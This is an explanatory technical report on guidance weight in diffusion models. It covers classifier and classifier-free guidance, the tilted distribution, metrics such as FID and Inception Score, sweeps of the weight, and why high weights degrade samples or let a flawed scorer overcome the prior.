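# Guidance weight and the degradation of samples in guided diffusion and decoding

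## How guidance steers a diffusion model

In machine learning, guidance steers a generative model while it produces a sample. At each step, the model supplies a direction toward outputs that resemble its training data, and a second signal pushes toward outputs that fit a request, such as a class label, a written prompt or a high rating from a model of human taste. A number called the weight sets the strength of this push. In *The geometry of diffusion guidance*, Dieleman (2023) writes that too low a weight usually has a negligible effect, while too high a weight usually produces distorted, low-quality samples.

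Guidance developed alongside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from a random starting point. Earlier researchers had noticed that a classifier could steer such a model. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, showed that this improved the images enough to overtake GANs, then the leading image generators. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, then introduced a variant that needs no classifier. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen both used it, and Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, considered guidance probably the main cause of the jump in image quality at that time.

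### Removing noise step by step

To a diffusion model an image is a long list of numbers. A small colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them. Training begins by spoiling real images with random noise, in amounts that run from barely visible to total. If x₀ is a clean image and ε is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, the spoiled image at step t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

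where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The quantity 1 − ᾱₜ is the variance of the noise, and it fixes the noise level. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. The variance βₜ of the fresh noise added at each step rose from 0.0001 to 0.02, and by the last step less than one per cent of the original pixel values' amplitude survives.

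During training, a clean image is mixed with the amount of noise set by a randomly chosen step t. A neural network then predicts that noise from the noisy image xₜ and the step number. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction, ε_θ(xₜ, t). The same network handles all noise levels.

Sampling runs the other way, from high noise to low. It starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current sample, the sampler subtracts a small part of that prediction, and then (in the original method) it adds a little fresh noise back:

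xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + fresh noise

The last step adds no noise and outputs the finished image. The prior is the distribution of images that this procedure produces when nothing steers it. It is a prior in the usual Bayesian sense because it describes how probable each image is before anyone makes a request.

Why take a thousand small steps, when the network's prediction already implies a clean image? Subtracting all the predicted noise at once gives

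x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

Because the model is trained with squared error, this denoised estimate approximates the mean of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ. At the highest noise levels, almost any image could have produced xₜ, so the estimate is close to the mean of the whole dataset and looks blurry. It sharpens as the noise falls. Dieleman compares the procedure to gradient descent, where each computed direction is valid only near the current point, so a large step along it would not give a useful result.

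The same prediction has a second reading, on which the mathematics of guidance rests. Let pₜ(x) be the probability density of noisy images at step t. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log pₜ(x), which is the direction of change that makes the noisy image more probable fastest. The link between the two readings is Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats as central to the subject. In the notation above it becomes

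∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = (√ᾱₜ · x̂₀ − xₜ) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

The score points from the noisy image toward a scaled copy of the denoised estimate, and it lengthens as the noise variance shrinks. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) proves the formula relating the score to the denoised estimate by writing pₜ as a mixture of normal distributions centred on the scaled clean images and differentiating. The formula is exact for a perfect denoiser. A real network only approximates the score and the denoised estimate. Both approximations are linear functions of the predicted noise, so adjusting one also adjusts the other.

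In this field, "score" can mean either the gradient of the log-density or the rating that a model gives an image. This report always calls the gradient "the score" and gives its formula or context nearby. A "scorer" is any model that rates samples and whose rating steers generation.

### Adding a classifier

Suppose the request is the class label y, "corgi" for example. The sampler now needs the score of corgi images alone. Bayes' rule gives their density as

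p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to x then removes p(y), which does not depend on the image:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first term on the right is the score that the diffusion model already provides. The second is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the label, which automatic differentiation can compute for any neural classifier. Adding a classifier therefore turns an unconditional image model into a conditional one without retraining the image model.

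All of this holds separately at each noise level, where x is the noisy image at that level. Dieleman corrected his 2022 essay after a reader objected that he had left out the noise level. The classifier must therefore work on images that are mostly noise. Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on images with noise added in the same way as in the diffusion model's training data, which makes it a noise-aware scorer. A classifier trained only on clean photographs is noise-unaware.

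Without guidance, the model draws the next, slightly cleaner sample from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. To condition on the label y, the sampler should multiply that distribution by p(y | x), the classifier's probability for the label at the cleaner sample x, and rescale the product so that it integrates to one. This is valid because the added noise is independent of the label, so once the cleaner sample is known, the noisier one carries no further information about the label.

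Sampling from the product exactly is usually intractable. Dhariwal and Nichol approximate the classifier's log-probability near μ by a straight line whose slope g is the gradient at μ. The approximation is accurate when steps are small, because the next sample then lands so close to μ that the log-probability is nearly linear over that distance. The logarithm of a normal density is a downward parabola, and adding a straight line moves its peak by Σg without changing its shape. The guided step therefore draws from a normal distribution with mean μ + Σg and the same variance as before.

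Algorithm 1 in their paper puts this into a loop, with one addition, a factor λ on the gradient:

1. Draw the starting sample from pure noise.
2. At each step, compute μ and Σ from the diffusion model.
3. Compute the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) from the classifier.
4. Draw the next sample from a normal distribution with mean μ + λΣ∇ log p(y | xₜ) and variance Σ.
5. After the last step, return the sample.

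The factor λ is the scorer weight. Bayes' rule gives λ = 1, but Dhariwal and Nichol raised it because, at that value, images from an unconditional model did not match their intended classes on inspection. Multiplying the gradient by λ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power λ, since λ∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)^λ. A λ above 1 therefore exaggerates the difference between an image to which the classifier assigns a fairly high probability of being a corgi and one to which it assigns a probability near 1.

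The argument about shifting a normal distribution's mean does not apply to samplers that add no fresh noise, such as the widely used DDIM. For these samplers, Dhariwal and Nichol instead subtract √(1 − ᾱₜ) times the classifier's gradient from the noise prediction. Because of how predicted noise relates to the score, this adds the classifier's gradient to the score.

### Doing without the classifier

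Ho and Salimans raised two objections to classifier guidance. First, it requires training an extra classifier on noisy data. Second, following a classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels is also how one builds an adversarial pattern, a change to an input that greatly alters a model's rating without a matching change in what people see. Because the common quality metrics also rely on an image classifier, part of the measured gain might come from fooling classifiers.

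Their alternative turns Bayes' rule round. A classifier is implicit in any pair of generative models, one conditional and one not, because p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) / p(x). In terms of gradients,

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

Both terms on the right are scores, and one network can supply both. During training the label is replaced at random by a special "no label" value, in some 10 to 20 per cent of cases by Dieleman's account, so the network learns to predict noise with and without the label. At sampling time it runs in both modes. Substituting the difference into the formula for classifier guidance and collecting terms gives

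guided prediction = γ · conditional prediction + (1 − γ) · unconditional prediction

The number γ is the guidance weight. At γ = 0 the label has no influence, and at γ = 1 the result is plain conditional sampling. Above 1 the formula extrapolates beyond the conditional prediction, along the line from the unconditional prediction to the conditional one. The same formula applies whether the model predicts the noise, the score or the clean image, because the two coefficients sum to one.

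Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so γ = 1 + w, and their w = 2 is γ = 3. A similar offset appears when a classifier guides a model that already receives the label, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's best results. Such a model already includes one factor of p(y | x), so a classifier weight of λ corresponds in theory to γ = 1 + λ. For an unconditional model, it corresponds to γ = λ.

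The implicit classifier is an idealization. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two unconstrained network outputs need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no actual classifier guiding the sampler. They therefore argue that the method is not an adversarial attack on a classifier. For the same reason, the Bayesian derivation motivates the formula but does not guarantee its result. Another reason the method tends to work better than an external classifier, according to Dieleman, is that a classifier can reach good accuracy through shortcuts while ignoring most of the image, whereas a generative model has to account for all of it. The method is less flexible, however, because the generative model must have seen every kind of request during training.

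### One guided step with numbers

In this example, each "image" is a single number. Half of the clean data equal −1 (class "left") and half equal +1 (class "right"). With only two clean values, every quantity above has an exact formula, so the example needs no neural network. The example uses the noise level ᾱₜ = 0.5, where signal and noise have equal shares. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this level is about a quarter of the way from clean data to pure noise, and one step there adds noise with a variance of about 0.005. Noisy "left" values scatter around −0.71 and noisy "right" values around +0.71.

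The current sample is xₜ = −0.5, and the request is "right". An exact classifier gives "right" a probability of 0.196 here. The denoised estimate is the average of the two clean values weighted by their probabilities, which gives 0.196 × 1 + 0.804 × (−1) = −0.609. No clean data point has that value, so the estimate is the one-dimensional counterpart of a blurred picture. Tweedie's formula gives the score as (0.707 × (−0.609) + 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.139.

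The gradient of the classifier's log-probability for "right" is 2.275, and adding it to the score gives 2.414. Computing the score of "right" data directly, with +1 as the denoised estimate, gives the same value, (0.707 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 2.414, as Bayes' rule requires at λ = 1.

For the step itself, the unguided mean is −0.501, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of √0.005, or 0.071. Guidance moves the mean by λ × 0.005 × 2.275:

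| λ | Shift of the mean | Guided mean | Shift as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | −0.489 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.034 | −0.466 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.114 | −0.387 | 1.6 |

At λ = 1 the guidance push is small compared with the randomness of a single step, and it affects the sample by accumulating over many steps. At λ = 10 it is larger than the randomness in one step. The push weakens as the sample moves toward the "right" values. At their centre, +0.71, the classifier assigns "right" a probability of 88 per cent, and its gradient has dropped from 2.275 to 0.337. The gradient never reaches zero, however, and a large λ multiplies what remains.

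Classifier-free guidance gives the same push in this example because the implicit classifier is exact. The conditional denoised estimate is +1 and the unconditional one is −0.609, so the guided estimate is 3 × 1 − 2 × (−0.609) = 4.2 at γ = 3 and 15.5 at γ = 10. No clean value exceeds 1, so the sampler is stepping toward a point where there are no data, although it takes only a short step before computing a new estimate.

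### Other scorers

The second signal does not have to be a class probability. The best-known alternative is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), introduced in OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. As *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) summarizes, its image encoder and text encoder learn a joint embedding space, in which the points for a matching image and text should be close together. The closeness of an image to a prompt then serves as a rating, and the gradient of that rating can replace the classifier's. Dhariwal and Nichol suggested training a noisy version of CLIP for this purpose.

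An attribute discriminator is a specialized scoring model that estimates whether a sample has a chosen property, such as a positive tone in text. It is usually smaller and easier to train than the generator, and developers can add it later for a property that nobody had in mind when training the generator.

### The tilted distribution and the prior as a brake

With a general scorer there may be no Bayes' rule to say what guidance ought to produce. The usual answer is the tilted distribution. Write p(x) for the prior over clean samples and r(x) for the scorer's rating. Then

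p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each sample keeps its prior probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its rating. If the rating is a classifier's log-probability, the factor is p(y | x)^λ, and λ = 1 gives back the ordinary conditional distribution.

What recommends this target is that it solves a trade-off. Among all distributions q over samples, p_λ is the one that maximizes

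average rating under q − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(x) / p(x)). It is zero when q equals the prior and grows as q favours samples that the prior makes rare. Lu's proof is short. Write out KL(q ‖ p_λ) from the definition of p_λ and it comes to KL(q ‖ p) − λ · (average rating) + log Z. Rearranged,

λ · (average rating) − KL(q ‖ p) = log Z − KL(q ‖ p_λ)

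The left side is λ times the quantity to be maximized. On the right, log Z is fixed and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum occurs when KL(q ‖ p_λ) is zero, which means q = p_λ.

The prior limits how far guidance can shift the distribution, and the limit weakens as λ grows. For a less likely image to become as probable as a more likely one, its rating must be higher by 1/λ times the difference in their log prior probabilities. Suppose image A is a million times more probable than image B under the prior, and the rating is the log of the class probability given by a classifier. At λ = 1, B becomes as probable as A in the tilted distribution only if the classifier gives it a million times A's class probability. At λ = 10, four times is enough, because 4¹⁰ is slightly over a million. A classifier that gives A a probability of 0.24 and B one of 0.96 therefore offsets the entire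 difference in prior probability. A classifier could plausibly be wrong by that much, especially on images as unusual as B.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives the exact tilted distribution for a normal prior and a rating equal to minus the squared distance from a target. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and the target is 2, the tilted distribution has mean 1.33 and variance 0.33 at λ = 1, and mean 1.90 and variance 0.05 at λ = 10. As the weight λ rises, the samples become less spread out and their mean moves smoothly toward the target without passing it.

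To sample the tilted distribution exactly, a guided sampler would need, at every noise level, the average of exp(λ r(x₀)) over all the clean images that the current noisy image might become. This average is intractable in general. The classifier and classifier-free rules replace it with a power of the noisy class probability, and Lu shows that the two are equal only at a weight of 1.

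## Recognising and measuring degraded samples

Oversaturated colour is usually the first fault people notice when they raise the guidance weight. Ho and Salimans remarked on the saturated colours in their samples at γ = 4. In an oversaturated image, hues are near their maximum strength, so grass looks neon and skin turns orange. The fault persists in later models. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, studied it in five models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used text-to-image model.

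When contrast is blown out, pale areas turn pure white and dark areas turn pure black. The detail inside them disappears, so a cloud becomes a blank patch. Strong guidance can cause either this or a loss of contrast. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction to the subject, lists collapsed contrast, washed-out texture and a drift in brightness across the whole picture among the common failures. It also lists attribute leakage, where guidance toward one property disturbs another. For example, a request for a red hat might redden the coat as well.

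A simplified composition is easy to mistake for a good image. The subject is large and centred on a plain background, whereas weaker guidance might have produced, for example, a dog half hidden in a garden. Repeated textures are easier to notice. Fur, petals or eyes spread beyond the object they belong to, often as near copies of one motif.

Adversarial patterns may look like faint grain or coloured speckle, or may be invisible. Researchers can find them by comparing the scorer's ratings with what people see. The two can disagree even at a low weight. At λ = 1, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50 per cent for images that did not match it.

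Loss of variety is visible only across several samples for the same prompt, for example when twenty images side by side share a pose, a viewpoint and a palette. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that samples at high guidance weights cluster around one typical image for the prompt.

### What the common metrics measure

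To assess thousands of images, researchers usually pass them through a trained image network and compare the resulting features, which are lists of numbers, with those of real photographs, rather than inspecting the images by eye.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses features from Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. It summarizes the real features by their mean μᵣ and covariance Σᵣ, does the same for the generated ones (μ_g and Σ_g), and computes

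FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Samples with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 get an FID of 0.25, and so do samples with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. FID is therefore sensitive to both lost variety and a shift in appearance, but one cannot tell from the score alone which has occurred.

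Inception Score takes the same network's class probabilities p(y | x) for each image and compares them with p(y), their average over all generated images:

Inception Score = exp(average of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

A higher Inception Score is better, and the score is high when the classifier network is confident about each image and the images as a whole cover many classes. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 1,000, which a model could reach by repeating one perfectly recognisable picture per class. The score does not measure variety within a class or compare the images directly with real photographs.

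Precision and recall measure sample quality and diversity separately, whereas FID combines them in one score. Each real image is given a ball in feature space whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, used five neighbours and 10,240 images.

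Dhariwal and Nichol also report sFID, a variant of FID whose features keep information about position, so it is more sensitive to large-scale structure. The table below gives the usual tendencies.

| Symptom | Where it tends to show | What can stay good regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colour, blown-out contrast | FID; precision, once the images leave the range of real ones | Inception Score, while the object remains recognisable |
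| Simplified composition | sFID, recall | Inception Score, precision |
| Repeated textures | sFID, precision | Inception Score |
| Adversarial patterns | Human inspection, an unrelated scorer | Any metric whose network has the same weakness |
| Loss of variety | Recall, FID | Inception Score, precision |

FID, precision and recall also depend on the reference images. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) used images generated at a guidance scale of 5 as its reference set. Precision and recall both peaked at that scale and fell on either side of it. The metrics measure resemblance to the reference set, so samples with garish colours would score higher if the reference images had garish colours too.

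### The two early sweeps

Dhariwal and Nichol compared no guidance with λ = 1 and λ = 10 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using both an unconditional and a class-conditional model.

| Model | λ | FID | sFID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 6.35 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 6.99 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
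| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 10.40 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 6.02 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 5.25 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 10.93 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the conditional model, FID is best at λ = 1 and nearly twice as high at λ = 10, while precision and Inception Score keep improving. Recall at λ = 10 is about half its unguided value. For the unconditional model, FID falls from 26.21 to 12.00 at λ = 10, but sFID rises from 6.35 to 10.40, so the spatial structure moved away from that of real photographs. In a finer sweep with a conditional model at 128 by 128 pixels, recall fell smoothly above λ = 1 as precision and Inception Score rose, and FID and sFID were best at an intermediate weight.

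Dhariwal and Nichol also claimed that they could raise the gradient scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". Their corgi pictures give this limited support. At λ = 10 the classifier's probabilities approached 100 per cent, and the animals looked more like corgis than at λ = 1, which an adversarial pattern would not achieve. But they used a noise-aware classifier and steered toward the class that the image was supposed to show. When *NatADiff* (2025) steered toward a wrong class instead, stronger classifier guidance fooled classifiers more often and could push samples away from natural images. The tenfold result therefore does not establish a safe range of λ for other kinds of scorer or target.

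Ho and Salimans ran a denser sweep with classifier-free guidance, generating 50,000 images at each weight. The table shows a selection of these weights, converted to γ. The 64-pixel results are from the model trained with 10 per cent label dropout, and the 128-pixel results are from sampling with 256 steps.

| γ | FID, 64 px | Inception Score, 64 px | FID, 128 px | Inception Score, 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
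| 1.0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3.0 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID is best at γ = 1.1 for the small images and 1.3 for the larger ones, while Inception Score is still rising at γ = 5, the highest weight tested. The paper's text describes FID as "monotonically decreasing" between these weights, but the tables show it rising, which means that the images match the data less well. Tuning by Inception Score alone would select γ = 5, where FID at 128 pixels is about three times worse than with no guidance.

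Weights that are equivalent under the formula γ = 1 + λ can affect FID differently in classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance. Setting λ = 1 more than halved Dhariwal and Nichol's FID at 256 pixels, whereas γ = 2 made Ho and Salimans's FID at 128 pixels slightly worse than it was without guidance.

### Sweeps on recent models

The best weight has changed since then, and it differs from model to model. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) tested γ from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1 on ImageNet at 256 pixels. Its L-size model reached its lowest FID, 1.47, at γ = 2.3. The smaller B-size model did best at 3.0, the highest value tested, so its optimum may be higher.

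Precision also falls eventually, which the early table did not show. In *Co-Evolving Paths and Flows via Path-Flow Alignment* (2026), one baseline model's precision rose from 0.850 to 0.875 as the weight increased, then fell to 0.872 and 0.868. The other three baselines also peaked partway through the sweep. The declines are small, about 0.01 or less, but they occur in all four baselines.

*SAGE* (2026) generated 10,000 images from text prompts at each of five weights, one image per prompt. The baseline model's FID was 31.5 points worse at γ = 10 than at γ = 1. People still commonly run text-to-image models at weights well above 1; *Guidance Matters* (2026) used 5.5 as its standard setting for SDXL. FID penalises lost variety, which may not matter to someone who wants one good picture.

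Pfrommer and colleagues measured that loss of variety on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, a recent text-to-image model, at γ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12. They chose prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, generated images from the same 512 starting noises at every weight, and used a vision-language model to label the results. To predict which outcome would become more common, they ran the sampler from starting noise with its coarse structure removed, which gives roughly the typical image for the prompt. The share of samples with the predicted outcome grew with γ, but some variety remained even at 12. Their main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases among those that started out nearly balanced, so it shows that the effect occurs but not how large it typically is.

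### Does guidance game its own metrics?

Ho and Salimans's worry about fooled classifiers applies to both FID and Inception Score. They also wondered whether classifier guidance was only making diffusion models more like GANs, which learn from the gradients of a classifier-like network and were already known to do well on these metrics.

Classifier-free guidance does not follow a classifier's gradient, yet in experiments it produced the same trade-off between FID and Inception Score as classifier guidance. At 128 pixels, its best FID of 2.43 beat the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol reached with a classifier. The improvement therefore does not require attacking a classifier.

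That leaves open whether an attack contributed to the earlier results, because a second method can reach the same numbers in a different way. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) offers some indirect evidence. It compared a classifier trained to resist adversarial patterns with an ordinary noise-aware one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The robust classifier gave a better FID at every scale tested, which suggests that part of the ordinary classifier's gradient was of little use for making images. But the differences were small. At the robust classifier's best reported setting, its FID was 7.58, compared with 7.65 for the ordinary classifier and 7.67 with no guidance.

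A metric can also mislead without any attack. Inception Score rewards images that a classifier labels confidently, and guidance moves samples toward such images even when the sampler uses no classifier. In Ho and Salimans's sweep at 128 pixels, Inception Score rises to 421 while FID worsens to 21.5, and the colours saturate in the samples they show at γ = 4. A better test would score the samples with a network trained differently from Inception-V3. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* does part of this by adding a distance based on DINOv2, a network trained on images without class labels.

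### A test protocol

The following procedure applies to either kind of guidance.

1. Fix the seeds. Use the same prompts and the same starting noise at every weight, so that each image has a direct counterpart. This also permits a paired test. Pfrommer and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the samples that changed category between two weights. If 60 dogs turn from left to right and 30 from right to left, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about twice in a thousand trials.

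2. Sweep the weights, starting from no guidance, until the check metrics have become clearly worse. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid. Choose the weight on one set of images and report results on another: *Co-Evolving Paths and Flows via Path-Flow Alignment* selected it on 10,000 images, reported FID on 50,000, and gave the spread over three ranges of seeds. Compare FID only between sets of equal size, because smaller sets tend to give higher values.

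3. Measure quality, variety and fit to the request separately. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) uses precision and FID for quality, and classifier accuracy or CLIP similarity for fit. For variety it uses recall and the average perceptual distance between pairs of samples. The pairwise distance needs no reference photographs, which helps with unusual prompts.

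4. Add a held-out scorer. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) computes accuracy with the classifier that did the guiding, as does *GradCheck* (2024). That confirms that the guidance reached its target, but a second classifier is needed to show that the class is really there. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) raises this concern explicitly and checks recall too, in case the samples have shrunk to a few easily classified images. The held-out scorer should differ in training data as well as architecture. *Guidance Matters* found that several common preference scorers share a bias toward high weights, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

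5. Ask people. The study in *SCALE* (2026) is a workable model: 20 participants each compared 15 pairs of images without knowing which system had made which, in random left-right order, with ties allowed. That gives 300 votes, enough to estimate a preference to within about six percentage points if the votes are independent, which votes from the same person rarely are. Overall preference is too blunt a question by itself. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports that annotators tended to pick the most distinctive image over the one that best matched the prompt. Ask about fit and visible defects separately, and show grids of samples when the question is variety.

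6. Fix the stopping rule before looking at the results. Stop raising the weight when the guiding score still improves but the held-out score or FID worsens by more than its seed-to-seed spread, when recall drops below a floor set in advance, or when people prefer the lower-weight image in most untied pairs. Then go back to the last weight that passed. The floor depends on the use. A designer who needs one illustration can set it low, but Ho and Salimans warn that lost variety may do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

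The rule would stop at γ = 1.3 or 1.4 in Ho and Salimans's 128-pixel sweep, with Inception Score as the quantity to raise and FID as the check. FID differs by only 0.06 between the two weights, so the choice depends on how much FID varies from seed to seed.

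## Where a rising weight overcomes the prior

At a low weight, the prior keeps samples close to the training data. At a high weight it may stop doing so, for three reasons. The tilted distribution may put most of its probability on bad samples, in which case even a perfect sampler returns them. The sampler may draw from a different distribution than the tilted one. Or it may carry a half-finished image into regions where the networks had almost no training data and their predictions are wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. More careful sampling corrects a sampling error, for example, but if the tilted distribution is at fault, it returns bad samples more reliably.

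### When the tilted distribution favours bad samples

The earlier comparison of two single images extends to whole regions. Let A be a region of good images and B a region of bad images that the scorer overrates. Write p_A and p_B for their total prior probabilities, and suppose for simplicity that every image in A has the rating r_A and every image in B the rating r_B. In the tilted distribution, the odds of B against A are

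(p_B / p_A) · exp(λ(r_B − r_A))

Region B overtakes A once these odds exceed 1, which gives the break-even condition:

λ · (r_B − r_A) > log(p_A / p_B)

Suppose B is a billion times rarer than A under the prior but scores 5 points higher. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so B overtakes A at λ = 20.7 / 5, or about 4.1. The switch is abrupt:

| λ | Share of samples that come from B |
|---|---|
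| 2 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

Someone who inspects a hundred images at λ = 3 will probably see nothing wrong, but at λ = 5 almost every image is bad.

Real ratings vary within a region, so r_B becomes (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of exp(λr) over B, and r_A changes in the same way. As λ rises, this quantity increases from the region's average rating toward its highest, so a few grossly overrated images can determine the outcome at a high weight.

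An upper limit on the ratings makes it harder for a rising weight to overcome the prior. A classifier's log-probability, for example, cannot exceed zero. If the classifier already gives the good images a probability of 0.9, a bad image's log-probability can be at most 0.105 higher, and a region a billion times rarer under the prior would need a λ of almost 200 to overtake. If a preference scorer's ratings have no upper limit, the difference can be larger, and a much smaller λ could be enough.

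A similar condition applies to classifier-free guidance, whose tilted distribution is p(x | y) · (p(x | y) / p(x))^(γ − 1), with the ratio of the two densities in place of the scorer. Suppose B is a thousand times less likely than A under the conditional model and a hundred thousand times less likely under the unconditional model. The ratio is then 100 times larger for B than for A, and B overtakes A at γ = 2.5. Both densities are estimates for very rare events, so a modest error in either can produce a difference that large.

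### Errors with heavy tails

Whether a rising weight eventually overcomes the prior depends on how quickly high ratings become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce text that a reward model rates highly. A KL penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its starting distribution. The best solution is again a tilted distribution, with λ equal to one over the penalty coefficient, so the results also apply to guidance.

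The rating can be split into true quality plus an error, and the effect of guidance depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. For example, suppose that a sample from the prior scores above s with probability 1/s³. The log-rarity of such samples is 3 log s, while their advantage in rating is roughly s or more. Since s grows faster than log s, the weight times the advantage exceeds the log-rarity for large enough s, however small the positive weight. At a weight of λ = 0.01, samples that score above about 2,300 together outweigh all the ordinary ones. Still more extreme samples outweigh those in turn, so the constant Z that should make the probabilities sum to one is infinite, and the tilted distribution does not exist.

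A KL penalty does not prevent this, as Kwa and colleagues prove by construction. They choose a high threshold t and move a probability of 10/t onto scores above it. With the 1/s³ tail and t = 1,000, such scores go from one sample in a billion to one in a hundred. The average rating rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the prior is only 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, e^(−s), a similar gain would require a divergence of about 10 however high the threshold. So when the error has a heavy tail and true quality does not, the average rating can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and average quality ends up no better than the prior's.

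The result reverses if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit. A counterexample shows why independence is necessary. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and error has standard deviation 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A rating of 10, the sum of quality and error, then requires either a quality ten standard deviations out or a mediocre sample with an error about five standard deviations out. Mediocre samples with large errors are far more common, so selecting for ever higher ratings yields samples whose average quality is never much above 1.

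The evidence on real scorers is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for text and found that the ratings looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous case with random input. They also searched for adversarial text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, rates highly. A language model that produced the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise its average rating by less than 0.03 points. But a light tail does not prevent overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that quality falls when training pushes a small reward model's rating too high, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality depended on each other in that case. Kwa and colleagues tested only text. Among image scorers, CLIP's similarity cannot have a heavy tail because it lies between −1 and 1, but an unbounded preference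 score could.

### Why the sampler misses the tilted distribution

To sample the tilted distribution, one would tilt the distribution of clean images, add noise, and use the score of the result at each noise level. Guidance reverses the order, combining the scores of densities that already include noise. As Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) note in *What does guidance do?*, tilting and adding noise do not commute.

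The earlier example with clean values of −1 and +1 shows how large the gap can be. The value +1 is "right" with probability 1 and −1 with probability 0. Raising these probabilities to a power does not change them, so the tilted distribution contains only +1 at every weight. Its score at the noisy sample xₜ = −0.5 is therefore always 2.414. Guidance instead uses 3 × 2.414 − 2 × 0.139 = 6.96 at γ = 3, and 22.9 at γ = 10. The example uses exact scores, so better networks would not close the gap.

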